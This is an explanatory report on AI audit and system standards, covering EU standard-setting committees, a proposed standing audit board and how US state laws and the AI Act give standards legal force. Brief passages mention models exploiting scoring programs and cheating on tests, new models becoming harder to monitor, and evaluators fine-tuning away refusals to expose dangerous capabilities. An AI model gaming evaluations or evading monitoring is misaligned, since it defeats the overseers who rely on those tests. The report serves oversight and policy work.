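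When a company writes requirements for its own systems, it also controls what happens if a system falls short. Manheim and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities. If a model's risk was too high, OpenAI would add safeguards until it could argue that the risk had fallen below the threshold. The safeguards may well have made the model safer, but OpenAI both set the threshold and judged whether the model was under it. Manheim and colleagues compare a company that sets its own standards to a business that refuses an outside audit of its accounts because it has already checked them.

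They still want AI companies to take an active part in writing standards. Auditors get more cooperation from companies that accept the rules, and someone who has never worked inside an AI company may write a standard that requires records nobody keeps.

### Academics

Outside researchers usually have less to gain from a lenient rule, and they can publish a draft standard without waiting for a committee to agree. The main weakness of such a draft is that nobody has to use it. For example, very few documents in the review of whole-system audits referred to an established standard.

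Manheim and colleagues think the growing number of proposals is itself a problem. Academic methods exist alongside unclear regulations and companies' own statements about which standards they follow, and no group has the authority to decide which are obsolete. A developer can therefore choose whichever method suits it and truthfully say it followed published research.

Academics can also have conflicts of interest. Lam and colleagues used their own framework in audits under New York City's law, so they stood to benefit if others adopted it. This conflict is much smaller than an AI company's, but readers should know about it.

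Academic drafts are probably most useful when someone with more power borrows from them. For example, a regulator could copy Jin and colleagues' advice to name who must do each task with very little effort.

### Regulators

Regulators have the best claim to decide whose interests should give way. Under the AI Act, the risk that remains after a developer has taken precautions must be "acceptable", but no engineering method can determine how much discrimination or how many missed tumours people should accept. A public authority that decides this answers to an elected government, and the people affected can lobby the authority or vote for a different government.

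The usual objection to having regulators write the standards is that they are slow and know too little. But private standards bodies can be slow too, and took more than three years to draft Europe's first harmonised AI standard. Legislators wrote the ban on nudification apps themselves much faster, though that rule was much easier to write than one on accuracy.

The European Commission has some expertise of its own. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that about a dozen officials reviewed every draft of the AI standards in February 2025. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies don't deliver adequate standards. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards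 weren't good enough.

### Who sits on the European committee

JTC 21, the committee that writes Europe's AI standards, doesn't publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn and other online sources for people who appeared to be involved. It identified 143 such people in its report *Bias baked in* (2025).

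| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

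The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership online. But consultants may have more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership on LinkedIn, which would make the corporate side look larger than it is.

The Commission has given two different accounts of the committee's membership. In January 2025 it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". A year later it told the Ombudsman that, according to a questionnaire the committee launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed in between, or people from industry may have been less likely to answer the questionnaire.

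The word "independents" could also explain the difference. In Corporate Europe Observatory's count, 65 of the 143 people worked for neither a corporation nor a consultancy. If seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, the non-industry group would have been 72, a bare majority. A consultant who works alone could honestly choose that label even with Microsoft as a client. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check how the questionnaire classified consultants.

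### Who writes and who votes

Counting committee members is a poor way to measure influence. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, says that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and everyone else then has to argue for changes.

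National standards bodies vote on European drafts, and each has a committee that agrees its position. Industry supplied more than half of the committee members in the three countries that Corporate Europe Observatory examined. In the United Kingdom, two of the 89 members came from civil society, and in the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 came from industry.

A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. They had to present the position their national committee had agreed, but people who lead delegations usually also have the time to shape it.

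The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standard-setting. They can join the discussions but can't vote. Each receives an average of between €366,000 and €1.65 million a year for its work on all standards, not just those for AI. That wouldn't pay for many full-time specialists across all the industries these organisations have to follow.

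Small-business and trade union organisations hold some important positions on JTC 21, so large companies don't run everything. The small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. Corporate Europe Observatory's most damaging stories come from unnamed sources.

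### A dispute over the meaning of risk

According to an anonymous expert cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, as its standard on quality management.

ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose biased hiring software denies 500 women a fair chance at an interview, but the vendor expects only two complaints, which it can settle for €10,000 each. The vendor could call this a small risk to its business, even though the harm to the women is serious.

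The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the purpose, and the committee wrote EN 18286 instead. The companies apparently lost on the main point, though according to Corporate Europe Observatory the dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year. Some of the group's interviewees suspected that big companies caused such delays on purpose, but they offered no proof.

This case suggests that public review can correct a standard that suits companies too well, but only if reviewers notice the problem. Reviewers can fairly easily spot a definition of risk that conflicts with the law. They would find it much harder to spot a test method that happens to favour one company's product, particularly if they are officials who did not attend the meetings where the experts chose it.

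### The Ombudsman's decision on secrecy

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission whether a process without public minutes or a list of participants allowed enough democratic control. The Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was a key principle of standardisation and part of the code of conduct that the standards bodies read out at every meeting. Under the same code, participants who use information that isn't in the official minutes may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation" of others without consent.

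In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asking that the Commission publish experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and make consultants name the clients they represent. The Commission replied that it held no documents showing who employed the experts. The committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each one. The Commission also argued that disclosing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards.

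Corporate Europe Observatory also proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of the knowledge it needs. That is a good reason to let companies take part, but it doesn't justify hiding who they are, since the committee could publish each expert's employer and clients without removing anyone.

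In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that these standards become part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled that the public interest required access to finished standards, but had not decided whether the same applied to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

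The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had meaningfully reviewed their work. She still suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness. The headline of her announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), mentions only those suggestions, so someone who read only the headline might think the Commission had lost.

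The Ombudsman's decision concerns only how the Commission behaved, because she investigates only EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. It therefore doesn't settle whether companies have too much influence on the committee, and outsiders still don't have the membership list they would need to find out.

Attempts to speed up the work have made the tension worse. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to have a small group of what they called "already-active experts" finish six delayed drafts. These experts knew the drafts, but selecting them this way is likely to favour organisations that can afford to send someone to every meeting. Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, reported strong opposition from specialists involved in the work and criticism that the decision broke the standards bodies' own rules.

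*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has since proposed a new law on European standardisation to replace the 2012 one. Legislators could use the new law to set disclosure rules for standards committees.

### NIST's zero drafts

In 2025 the US agency NIST began piloting another way to combine public input with private standard-setting. NIST collects ideas from the public, writes a preliminary text that it calls a *zero draft*, and offers it to a private standards body, which can revise and approve it through its normal procedure. The early topics included how to document AI models and datasets and how to test AI systems.

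This addresses the empty page that Shrishak describes. If a public agency supplies the first draft, a company's internal policy no longer becomes the starting point because nobody else had time to write one. People who can't spend years in meetings can also send NIST a comment at the beginning, when the text is easier to change.

The private body still has the final say on its standard. Suppose a zero draft says that testers must report every failed attempt, and companies on the committee later change "must" to "should". A member of the public could compare the two versions and ask who wanted the change, but stopping it would still require people on the committee who opposed it.

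NIST's zero drafts suit standards for documentation and test methods, where the difficulty is largely technical. They would help less with setting a pass mark, which requires deciding how much harm is acceptable. NIST is a technical agency, and a committee that adopted its suggested threshold would have no better mandate to decide that than before.

### A standing board for audit standards

Manheim and colleagues want a permanent AI Audit Standards Board because a group that finishes a document and disbands can't respond to the next model. The board would issue new guidance as problems came up, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does. They also cite the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which writes letters explaining how its existing rules apply to new situations. An auditor facing a new kind of AI agent could ask the board how to test it instead of waiting years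 for the next edition of a standard.

The board would develop procedures for three kinds of audit. For a model that helps doctors with diagnoses, they might work as follows:

- A system-level audit checks the model against basic criteria for safety, ethics and transparency.
- A governance-level audit examines how the company manages risk, with procedures adapted to medicine.
- An application audit applies extra standards for diagnosis, the purpose for which doctors use the model.

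The same model might need different audits for different uses. Manheim and colleagues would hold AI that designs dental implants to higher standards than AI that designs car parts, and would monitor AI that designs car parts more closely than AI that designs objects for online games. A general-purpose model could do all three jobs, so several sets of standards might apply to it at once, which could become expensive. Manheim and colleagues don't explain how an auditor should choose among the thousands of uses that a chatbot might have.

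The board would also have to balance secrecy with access. Manheim and colleagues accept that auditors may work inside a company under confidentiality agreements, because they need to talk freely to its engineers. But the agreements should be public, so that readers know what the auditor may be unable to tell them. An individual auditor who depends on the company for work can hardly insist on this, but a board could require it of everyone.

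### Principles and rules

Manheim and colleagues prefer standards based on principles to detailed rules. The principles they suggest include that developers be open about a model's training and inputs, and that they record their training plans, including safety measures, in advance. They also want commitments on safety at each stage of release and on monitoring afterwards, with outsiders verifying all of this.

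A principle of openness, as in the red-teaming example, covers methods that its writers never thought of, and an auditor can object if a developer's description is too vague to be useful.

Manheim and colleagues cite accounting research in which principles led to better auditing than rules did. The DNA laboratories are evidence for rules, since their duty to "consider" analysts' errors was close to a principle and was easy to satisfy. Accountants can interpret broad principles using a long tradition of case law, inspections and professional discipline. AI auditors have little of this, so they probably need more detailed rules at first.

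Manheim and colleagues accept that some mixture of principles with rules and minimum standards to put them into practice is "both inevitable and wise". For example, the board could adopt the principle that auditors must report the effects of missing data, and a rule that they give the highest and lowest impact ratios the missing data could produce. If someone developed a better calculation, the board could replace the rule and keep the principle.

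### What the proposal leaves open

Manheim and colleagues deliberately leave the board's structure, funding and governance to others. They want AI companies, auditors, regulators and international agencies to work these out together. That coalition would also decide whether the board should:

- only publish standards, or also accredit audit firms and individual auditors
- run or oversee some tests itself
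- collect audit results and analyse them

A standing board's design would depend on its functions. A board that only publishes standards could have a small staff and no legal powers. One that accredits auditors could end a firm's business, so it would need an appeals process and protection from lawsuits. If it also ran tests, it would need the computing power and security to handle the most dangerous models.

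The board's funding is just as important. If the largest AI companies paid voluntarily, they could threaten to stop. A compulsory fee would be safer, but only a government could impose one, and Manheim and colleagues want a body that isn't tied to a single government. They acknowledge that the board would not by itself prevent *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to oversee it. The coalition that would design the board includes the companies whose influence the board would have to resist. Manheim and colleagues leave people harmed by AI systems off their list of groups that need to push for the board, although they argue elsewhere in the paper that those people must have a say in what auditors examine.

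Manheim and colleagues also softened their argument between versions. In the 2024 preprint they called creating auditing standards "actively harmful", but in the 2025 abstract they wrote only that current approaches "can be actively harmful". The later wording is easier to defend because the board they propose would itself create auditing standards. Their underlying complaint in both versions is that there are too many uncoordinated standards, and in the 2025 introduction they still call the current approach to standards for AI systems harmful, without the qualifier "can be".

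A new board could add to the clutter of existing guidance if nobody deferred to it. If a developer already faces six sets of guidance, a seventh helps only if it replaces some of the others, so regulators, buyers or insurers have to agree to use it. Manheim and colleagues hope the board would work alongside existing bodies, but a publication schedule and a good reputation may not be enough to achieve this.

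### Tests that a model must pass

Manheim and colleagues say audits should "not create requirements," which is hard to reconcile with their wish for standard-setting groups to define tests that models must pass.

The two positions are compatible if a standards group sets the tests and different people carry out the audits. An auditor can report that a model failed a test without having decided that the test should be compulsory. Manheim and colleagues allow for this, since they say an audit may find that an AI system does or doesn't meet a given standard.

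But they also say that whether to require something is up to regulators and lawmakers, "not those who design or carry out audits". The proposed board would design audits. If it also helped define compulsory tests, it would be making a decision that they want to leave to regulators and lawmakers. Their system-level audits have the same problem, because somebody has to choose the basic safety criteria that a model must meet.

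A compulsory test is also open to their own objection that developers treat limits as targets, and a standing board would not remove that incentive. The board could help by revising the limit more often than a legislature could, but developers would then aim for the new limit.

The simplest fix is to divide the work. Suppose the test consists of 40 simulated cyberattacks. The board would decide which attacks to include, how many attempts the model gets and how testers should deal with cheating. An auditor would run the test and report that the model completed 12 of the 40. A regulator or legislature would decide in advance how many successful attacks were too many, and would have the power to stop the release. This keeps the board's technical flexibility and respects the principle that lawmakers set requirements. Dividing the work would be slower in an emergency, so a legislature might let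 the board recommend a temporary halt while the regulator decides.

### A European taskforce and licensed verifiers

In 2024 Patricia Paskov and colleagues proposed a taskforce on standards for evaluating general-purpose AI, within the bodies that the EU created under the AI Act. The taskforce would work on the quality of evaluations, including whether a test measures what it should and whether others can reproduce its results. Its remit would be much narrower than that of the board Manheim and colleagues propose, which would also deal with companies' governance and specific uses such as medicine.

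The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed *regulatory markets* in 2023. A government would decide what results it wanted and license private organisations to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed organisation. These organisations would compete to find cheaper and better methods. Advocates of similar schemes often call them *independent verification organisations*.

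| Proposal | Who writes audit methods | Who sets requirements for AI systems | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing board | One board | Lawmakers in one passage, standard-setters in another | Companies ignore the board or capture it |
| EU taskforce | A group inside the EU's AI institutions | Existing EU law | It stays small and covers only Europe |
| Licensed verifiers | Several competing private bodies | Government sets the goals; verifiers fill in the details | Companies choose the most lenient verifier |

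Suppose the government sets a minimum impact ratio of 0.80 for hiring software and licenses verifiers to check that vendors meet it. One verifier checks its clients' records every month, while another reviews the software's design and then checks the ratio once a year. If both verifiers' clients meet the minimum, vendors will choose the cheaper method, and the public loses nothing. If the second verifier's clients average 0.70, the government should revoke that verifier's licence.

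The government has to learn the true ratio without relying on the verifier's word. Licensed verifiers' work would need to be checked with repeat measurements like those that exposed the false reports in Gujarat. Without these checks, competition could reward the verifier that found the fewest problems.

The scheme also works badly for harms that are rare and very large. A government can compare average impact ratios across verifiers every year, but revoking a verifier's licence after a model it approved has helped someone make a biological weapon would be too late. For such risks, the government would have to judge verifiers by their methods, which would again require an audit standard.

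The taskforce seems the easiest of the three to set up, because the institutions already exist and the law requires evaluations of the most capable models. It could also start from guidance such as the international network's document on automated evaluations. As part of the EU's institutions, it would have direct access to the officials who enforce the law, but companies elsewhere might see its methods as European rules rather than general good practice.

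### Different authors for different rules

Who should write a standard depends on the kind of rule it contains. A pass mark for an AI system affects who is harmed by its mistakes. In hiring, a higher minimum ratio between groups' selection rates may help rejected applicants and cost employers money. In medicine, requiring a system to find more tumours may mean more false alarms for healthy patients. Public authorities should make these choices, using evidence from companies on what is feasible and what it would cost.

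Rules on how to conduct an audit involve fewer choices of this sort, although somebody must still decide which harms auditors look for. These rules need frequent revision by people who understand both auditing and AI, which favours a standing body. AI companies should be able to advise this body but not control it, because they gain directly if auditors see or publish less. Auditors have interests too, since they earn more from rules that require longer audits, and established firms may like qualifications that keep out new competitors. The body therefore needs members who neither build AI nor sell audits.

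Test methods are the most natural place for companies to contribute. An engineer who has watched a model exploit a scoring program can help write a better one, but shouldn't see the secret questions in a test that their company's next model has to pass.

The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards supports keeping audit standards separate from system standards. One criterion is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a business's competence or resources, so a rule on who is qualified to audit hiring software wouldn't belong in a harmonised standard. The criterion can't be absolute, since EN 18286 governs how a company manages its work, but that standard supports a part of the AI Act that specifically requires a quality management system.

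In American finance, the SEC's oversight of the FASB and the PCAOB protects investors from companies that would like to write their own rules. But it also leaves both boards exposed to whoever controls the SEC, as the SEC's recent replacement of most of the PCAOB's board shows. An AI audit board would need fixed terms for its members and funding that neither the companies nor a new government could quickly cut off.

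## Whether either kind of standard binds in law

Audit standards and standards for AI systems are both voluntary until something else gives them force. A standards body can't fine a company that ignores its standard, but a legislature can write the standard into a statute, a customer can put it in a contract, and a judge can use it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

### Four combinations

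A law can demand something of the AI system, demand an outside audit, demand both, or demand neither.

| | No outside audit required | Outside audit required |
|---|---|---|
| No required result for the system | California's SB 53, on the most advanced models | New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring software |
| Requirements for the system | Hiring software under the EU's AI Act, from December 2027 | Facial recognition under the AI Act, from December 2027, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards |

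The AI Act lets providers assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, according to *Article 43* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. This covers systems used in critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration and the courts. Under this procedure, called *internal control*, the provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks its design and development process, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The requirements are binding, but no outside body has to confirm that the system meets them before it goes on sale.

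Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the exception. A provider that has fully applied the harmonised standards may choose between internal control and a *notified body*, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. If the standards don't exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. Finishing the standards will therefore let facial recognition vendors do without the outside assessor, whereas people who want system requirements written first usually expect audits to follow once the requirements are ready.

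The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other high-risk uses without a new act of parliament. It would have to consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. Any provider that substantially modifies its system must repeat the assessment. If the system keeps learning after its sale, changes the provider planned and documented beforehand don't count as substantial modifications. The Commission warns that its online text does not yet include the July 2026 amendments to Article 43, so some details may have changed.

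### When a statute names a standard

A standard gains legal force most directly when a statute requires companies to follow it. A company that ignores the standard then breaks the statute and faces its penalties.

A legislature that cites a standard in a statute has to decide whether to name one edition or whichever is the latest. Suppose the 2026 edition of an audit standard measures the impact ratio across all of an employer's jobs, and the 2028 edition measures it within each job. If the statute names the 2026 edition, auditors must use the old method until the legislature changes the law. If the statute names the latest edition, the required method changes as soon as the 2028 edition takes effect, but a private committee has then changed a legal duty without a vote by any elected official.

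Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, refers to standards more vaguely. From 2028 the largest developers of frontier models must undergo a yearly audit, and the auditor must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. "Generally accepted auditing standards" has a settled meaning in financial auditing, but no such standards exist for auditing how a company controls the risk that its model helps someone build a weapon. One auditor might follow ISAE 3000 and another a method from an academic paper, and both could claim to comply.

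The Illinois law itself sets some of the missing requirements for audits. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor needs expertise in the safety of frontier models. A developer that fails to get the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Illinois has thus given legal force to audit standards that nobody has finished writing, and the audit duty starts about 18 months after the law's signing.

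### The presumption of conformity

The EU uses a less direct route. Article 40 of the AI Act gives harmonised standards a legal effect but leaves companies free to ignore them. For the Act's rule that high-risk systems must automatically record events, it would work like this:

1. The Act imposes the duty to keep these records. It binds every provider.
2. At the Commission's request, the standards bodies write a standard on how to keep them.
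3. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and cites it in the Official Journal. An annex shows which clause of the standard matches which legal requirement.
4. The law presumes that a system built to the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers.
5. If a public authority thinks the system breaks the law anyway, the authority has to prove it. The European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof.

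A vendor is legally free to use its own method of keeping records, but then has to show that the method satisfies the Act. This may be too expensive to be a practical choice. For example, if following the standard costs €50,000 and proving that another method is just as good costs €200,000, few vendors will choose the other method.

The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a vendor can't use a standard on record-keeping to defend a biased hiring tool. The Joint Research Centre adds that a document containing only guidance and recommendations can't create a presumption. If companies on a drafting committee change "must" to "should", they therefore weaken the duty and lose some of the legal protection it would have given them.

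European law can give force to standards for assessors in the same way as it does to standards for AI systems. The AI Act sets requirements for the independence and competence of notified bodies, and Article 32 presumes that a body meets them if it satisfies the relevant harmonised standards.

### Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice

A private organisation writes harmonised standards, so it was long unclear whether they counted as law. In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, Irish Asphalt had a contract to supply crushed stone that met an Irish standard, which implemented a harmonised European one (RENFORCE Blog, 2017). The stone did not meet the standard, a building that used it suffered massive damage, and the builder sued for the cost of repairs. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU court about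 the legal nature of the European standard.

The Court held that it could interpret the standard because the standard was part of EU law. But according to EU Law Radar, it left to national law whether such a standard is an implied term of a private contract. Irish Asphalt had to meet the standard because it had agreed to, and the ruling did not impose the standard on suppliers who hadn't.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) interprets it narrowly, taking the phrase "part of Union law" to concern only the Court's power to answer questions from national courts.

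The Court's judgment of 5 March 2024 makes that reading harder to defend. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests. A lower EU court sided with the Commission, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside, as FRA's *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment* records. IPPT's *Toy safety standards part of EU law* (2024) quotes the central reason, that the standards "form part of EU law owing to their legal effects". The public therefore had an overriding interest in seeing them. The case concerned access to documents, not questions from national courts.

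Neither ruling makes a harmonised standard compulsory. Under them, national courts that disagree about a clause in an AI standard can ask the Court of Justice to interpret it. A job applicant rejected by software also has a strong argument for seeing the standard the vendor says it followed.

### Contracts and insurance

A contract can make either kind of standard binding without legislation. An employer could require its software vendor to keep the impact ratio at 0.80 or above, measure it by a published method, and pay for an independent audit every year. If the auditor found a ratio of 0.70, the employer could claim any remedy in the contract, such as a refund.

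The weakness of a contract is that normally only the parties can enforce it. The rejected applicants didn't sign it, and an employer that likes the software may not bother to complain. Governments have more influence as buyers, because a standard in their purchasing terms applies to every company that wants to bid.

An insurer can make an audit a condition of cover, so a vendor that skipped the audit might have to pay a large claim itself. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses insurance, procurement and investor pressure as ways to get companies to adopt audits. None of these affects a developer that can do without the insurer, the customer or the investor.

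### Safe harbours

A *safe harbour* protects a company from liability if it has followed a recognised standard. Ohio passed an early safe harbour law for data security in 2018. A company sued by customers for failing to protect their records from theft has a defence if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST. When a framework changes, the company has a year to conform to the new version.

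Texas applied the idea to AI in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can escape liability if it substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's document, so NIST, which can't regulate anyone in Texas, can change who has a defence there by revising a voluntary text.

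These safe harbours reward companies for meeting organisational requirements. If a good process is enough for a defence, people whom the system treats unfairly may have no remedy. A legislature could instead tie the defence to results, or to an audit by someone the company didn't choose, but it would then need a system requirement or an audit standard good enough to rely on.

### Negligence

Even where no statute mentions a standard, it can affect a lawsuit for *negligence*, the failure to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

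*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a standard for medical AI recommends a test that costs $20,000, and a vendor skips it. The test would have removed a 2% chance of an error that causes $5 million of harm. The expected loss is $100,000 (0.02 × $5 million), five times the cost of the test, so the vendor was careless. A patient injured by the error could use the standard to show that experts knew about the test and considered it practical.

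Following the standard helps the vendor's defence but doesn't guarantee success. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the court still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an available precaution. A judge could likewise hold an AI company responsible even if it followed the same weak standard as the rest of its industry.

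Audits can also produce evidence against the company that paid for them. Cooley (2026) warns clients that findings from audits in Illinois may appear in investigations and lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. If companies send the most embarrassing findings through their lawyers, the public may learn less from the audits.

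### False claims of compliance

A company that has no duty to follow a standard can still break the law by falsely claiming to follow it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims to customers, and false claims to the government can cost a company much more.

The defence contractor MORSECORP, for example, had contracts that required it to follow a NIST standard on data security and to report a score for how fully it had done so. In 2021 it reported 104 out of 110. The next year an outside consultant found that the true score was −142. After that the company could hardly claim not to know that its reported score was false, but it didn't correct the figure for almost a year. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

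California's SB 53 applies the same idea to promises that AI developers make about themselves. It forbids the largest developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their own safety frameworks, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This liability gives companies a reason to be accurate but also to be vague, because a company that says it "draws on" a standard has promised almost nothing that a court could test.

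### Evidence in criminal trials

ASB 018, the standard for testing DNA software, has gained legal influence through the rules of evidence. Before a jury sees the software's output, a US federal judge may hold a hearing on whether it is reliable enough. One factor the judge considers is whether standards control how people use the technique. Jin and colleagues report that in *U.S. v. Anderson* the court found that the software complied with the relevant standards and concluded that "this factor weighs in favor of admissibility".

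The court treated compliance as one factor among several, not as decisive. But Jin and colleagues had found that a laboratory could comply with ASB 018 after very weak testing. They worry that a judge may see that a standard exists and not investigate further.

The courts in *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston* looked further and excluded the software's output because the DNA samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. In *U.S. v. Lewis*, the court admitted some results and excluded others after considering similar questions. The laboratories' own tests limited what prosecutors could use, which is a good reason for an audit standard to require auditors to state the limits of their tests.

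### Frontier models in the European Union

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for *systemic risks*, such as large-scale cyberattacks, but doesn't itself require an outside evaluator. Developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission has endorsed, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator.

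The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Signatories can use it to help show that they comply with the Act, but they don't get the presumption of conformity. The Act still binds developers that refuse to sign, and they have to show compliance another way.

Under the Code, outside evaluators must get "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. "Appropriate" may refer to best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They suggest a level of access to match each:

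| Term in the Code | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update |
| State of the art | See some of the internal workings, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in abilities |
| More innovative | See all the internal workings and train the model further | Comprehensive | A step-change in abilities |

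These levels are a proposal, and no developer has to use them. An evaluator's level of access could determine what they find. An evaluator who can only ask questions may see a model refuse to help with a cyberattack and report that it is harmless, while one who can train the model further may remove the refusals and find that it can help with the attack.

Time matters too, because an evaluator with only a week has little chance to design new tests or find out why a result looks wrong. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and AISI, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They describe evaluations of more than 20 working days as the generous end of the range.

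The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict the model or remove it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software are not yet enforceable, but the ban on nudification apps has just begun to apply.

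So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after safety incidents at both companies. It wants to know how many incidents took place, where they affected the EU and how the companies have changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open that month.

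### Frontier models in California, New York and Illinois

No US state requires audits of frontier models yet. Neither California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, includes an audit requirement. Illinois will be the first state to require them, in 2028.

The three laws are otherwise much alike. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they place their strictest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing *catastrophic risks*, which are risks that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

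According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version of New York's law that the governor signed in December 2025 required a yearly independent audit. It also banned the release of a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", which is a vague requirement for the system itself. The amended version of March 2026 dropped both rules before either took effect and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

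The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) blames heavy industry influence for the loss of the audits. California's expert group had also recommended third-party audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, but the legislature left them out.

New York is still preparing to enforce what remains. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general set up a dedicated unit in November and that developers can already register. Shanklin's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026) reports that a state research centre will check AI companies' work itself. That could give New York some independent evidence without requiring developers to hire auditors.

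Illinois's audits will check whether a developer has followed its own framework, not whether its model is safe enough. Akerman compares the law to securities regulation, which requires companies to disclose facts and leaves investors to judge them. Suppose two developers test their models on the same set of simulated cyberattacks, and both models complete 40%. Developer A's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 20%, while Developer B has set its threshold at 60%. If both release their models without the safeguards, only A has broken its framework, although the models are equally dangerous by this measure.

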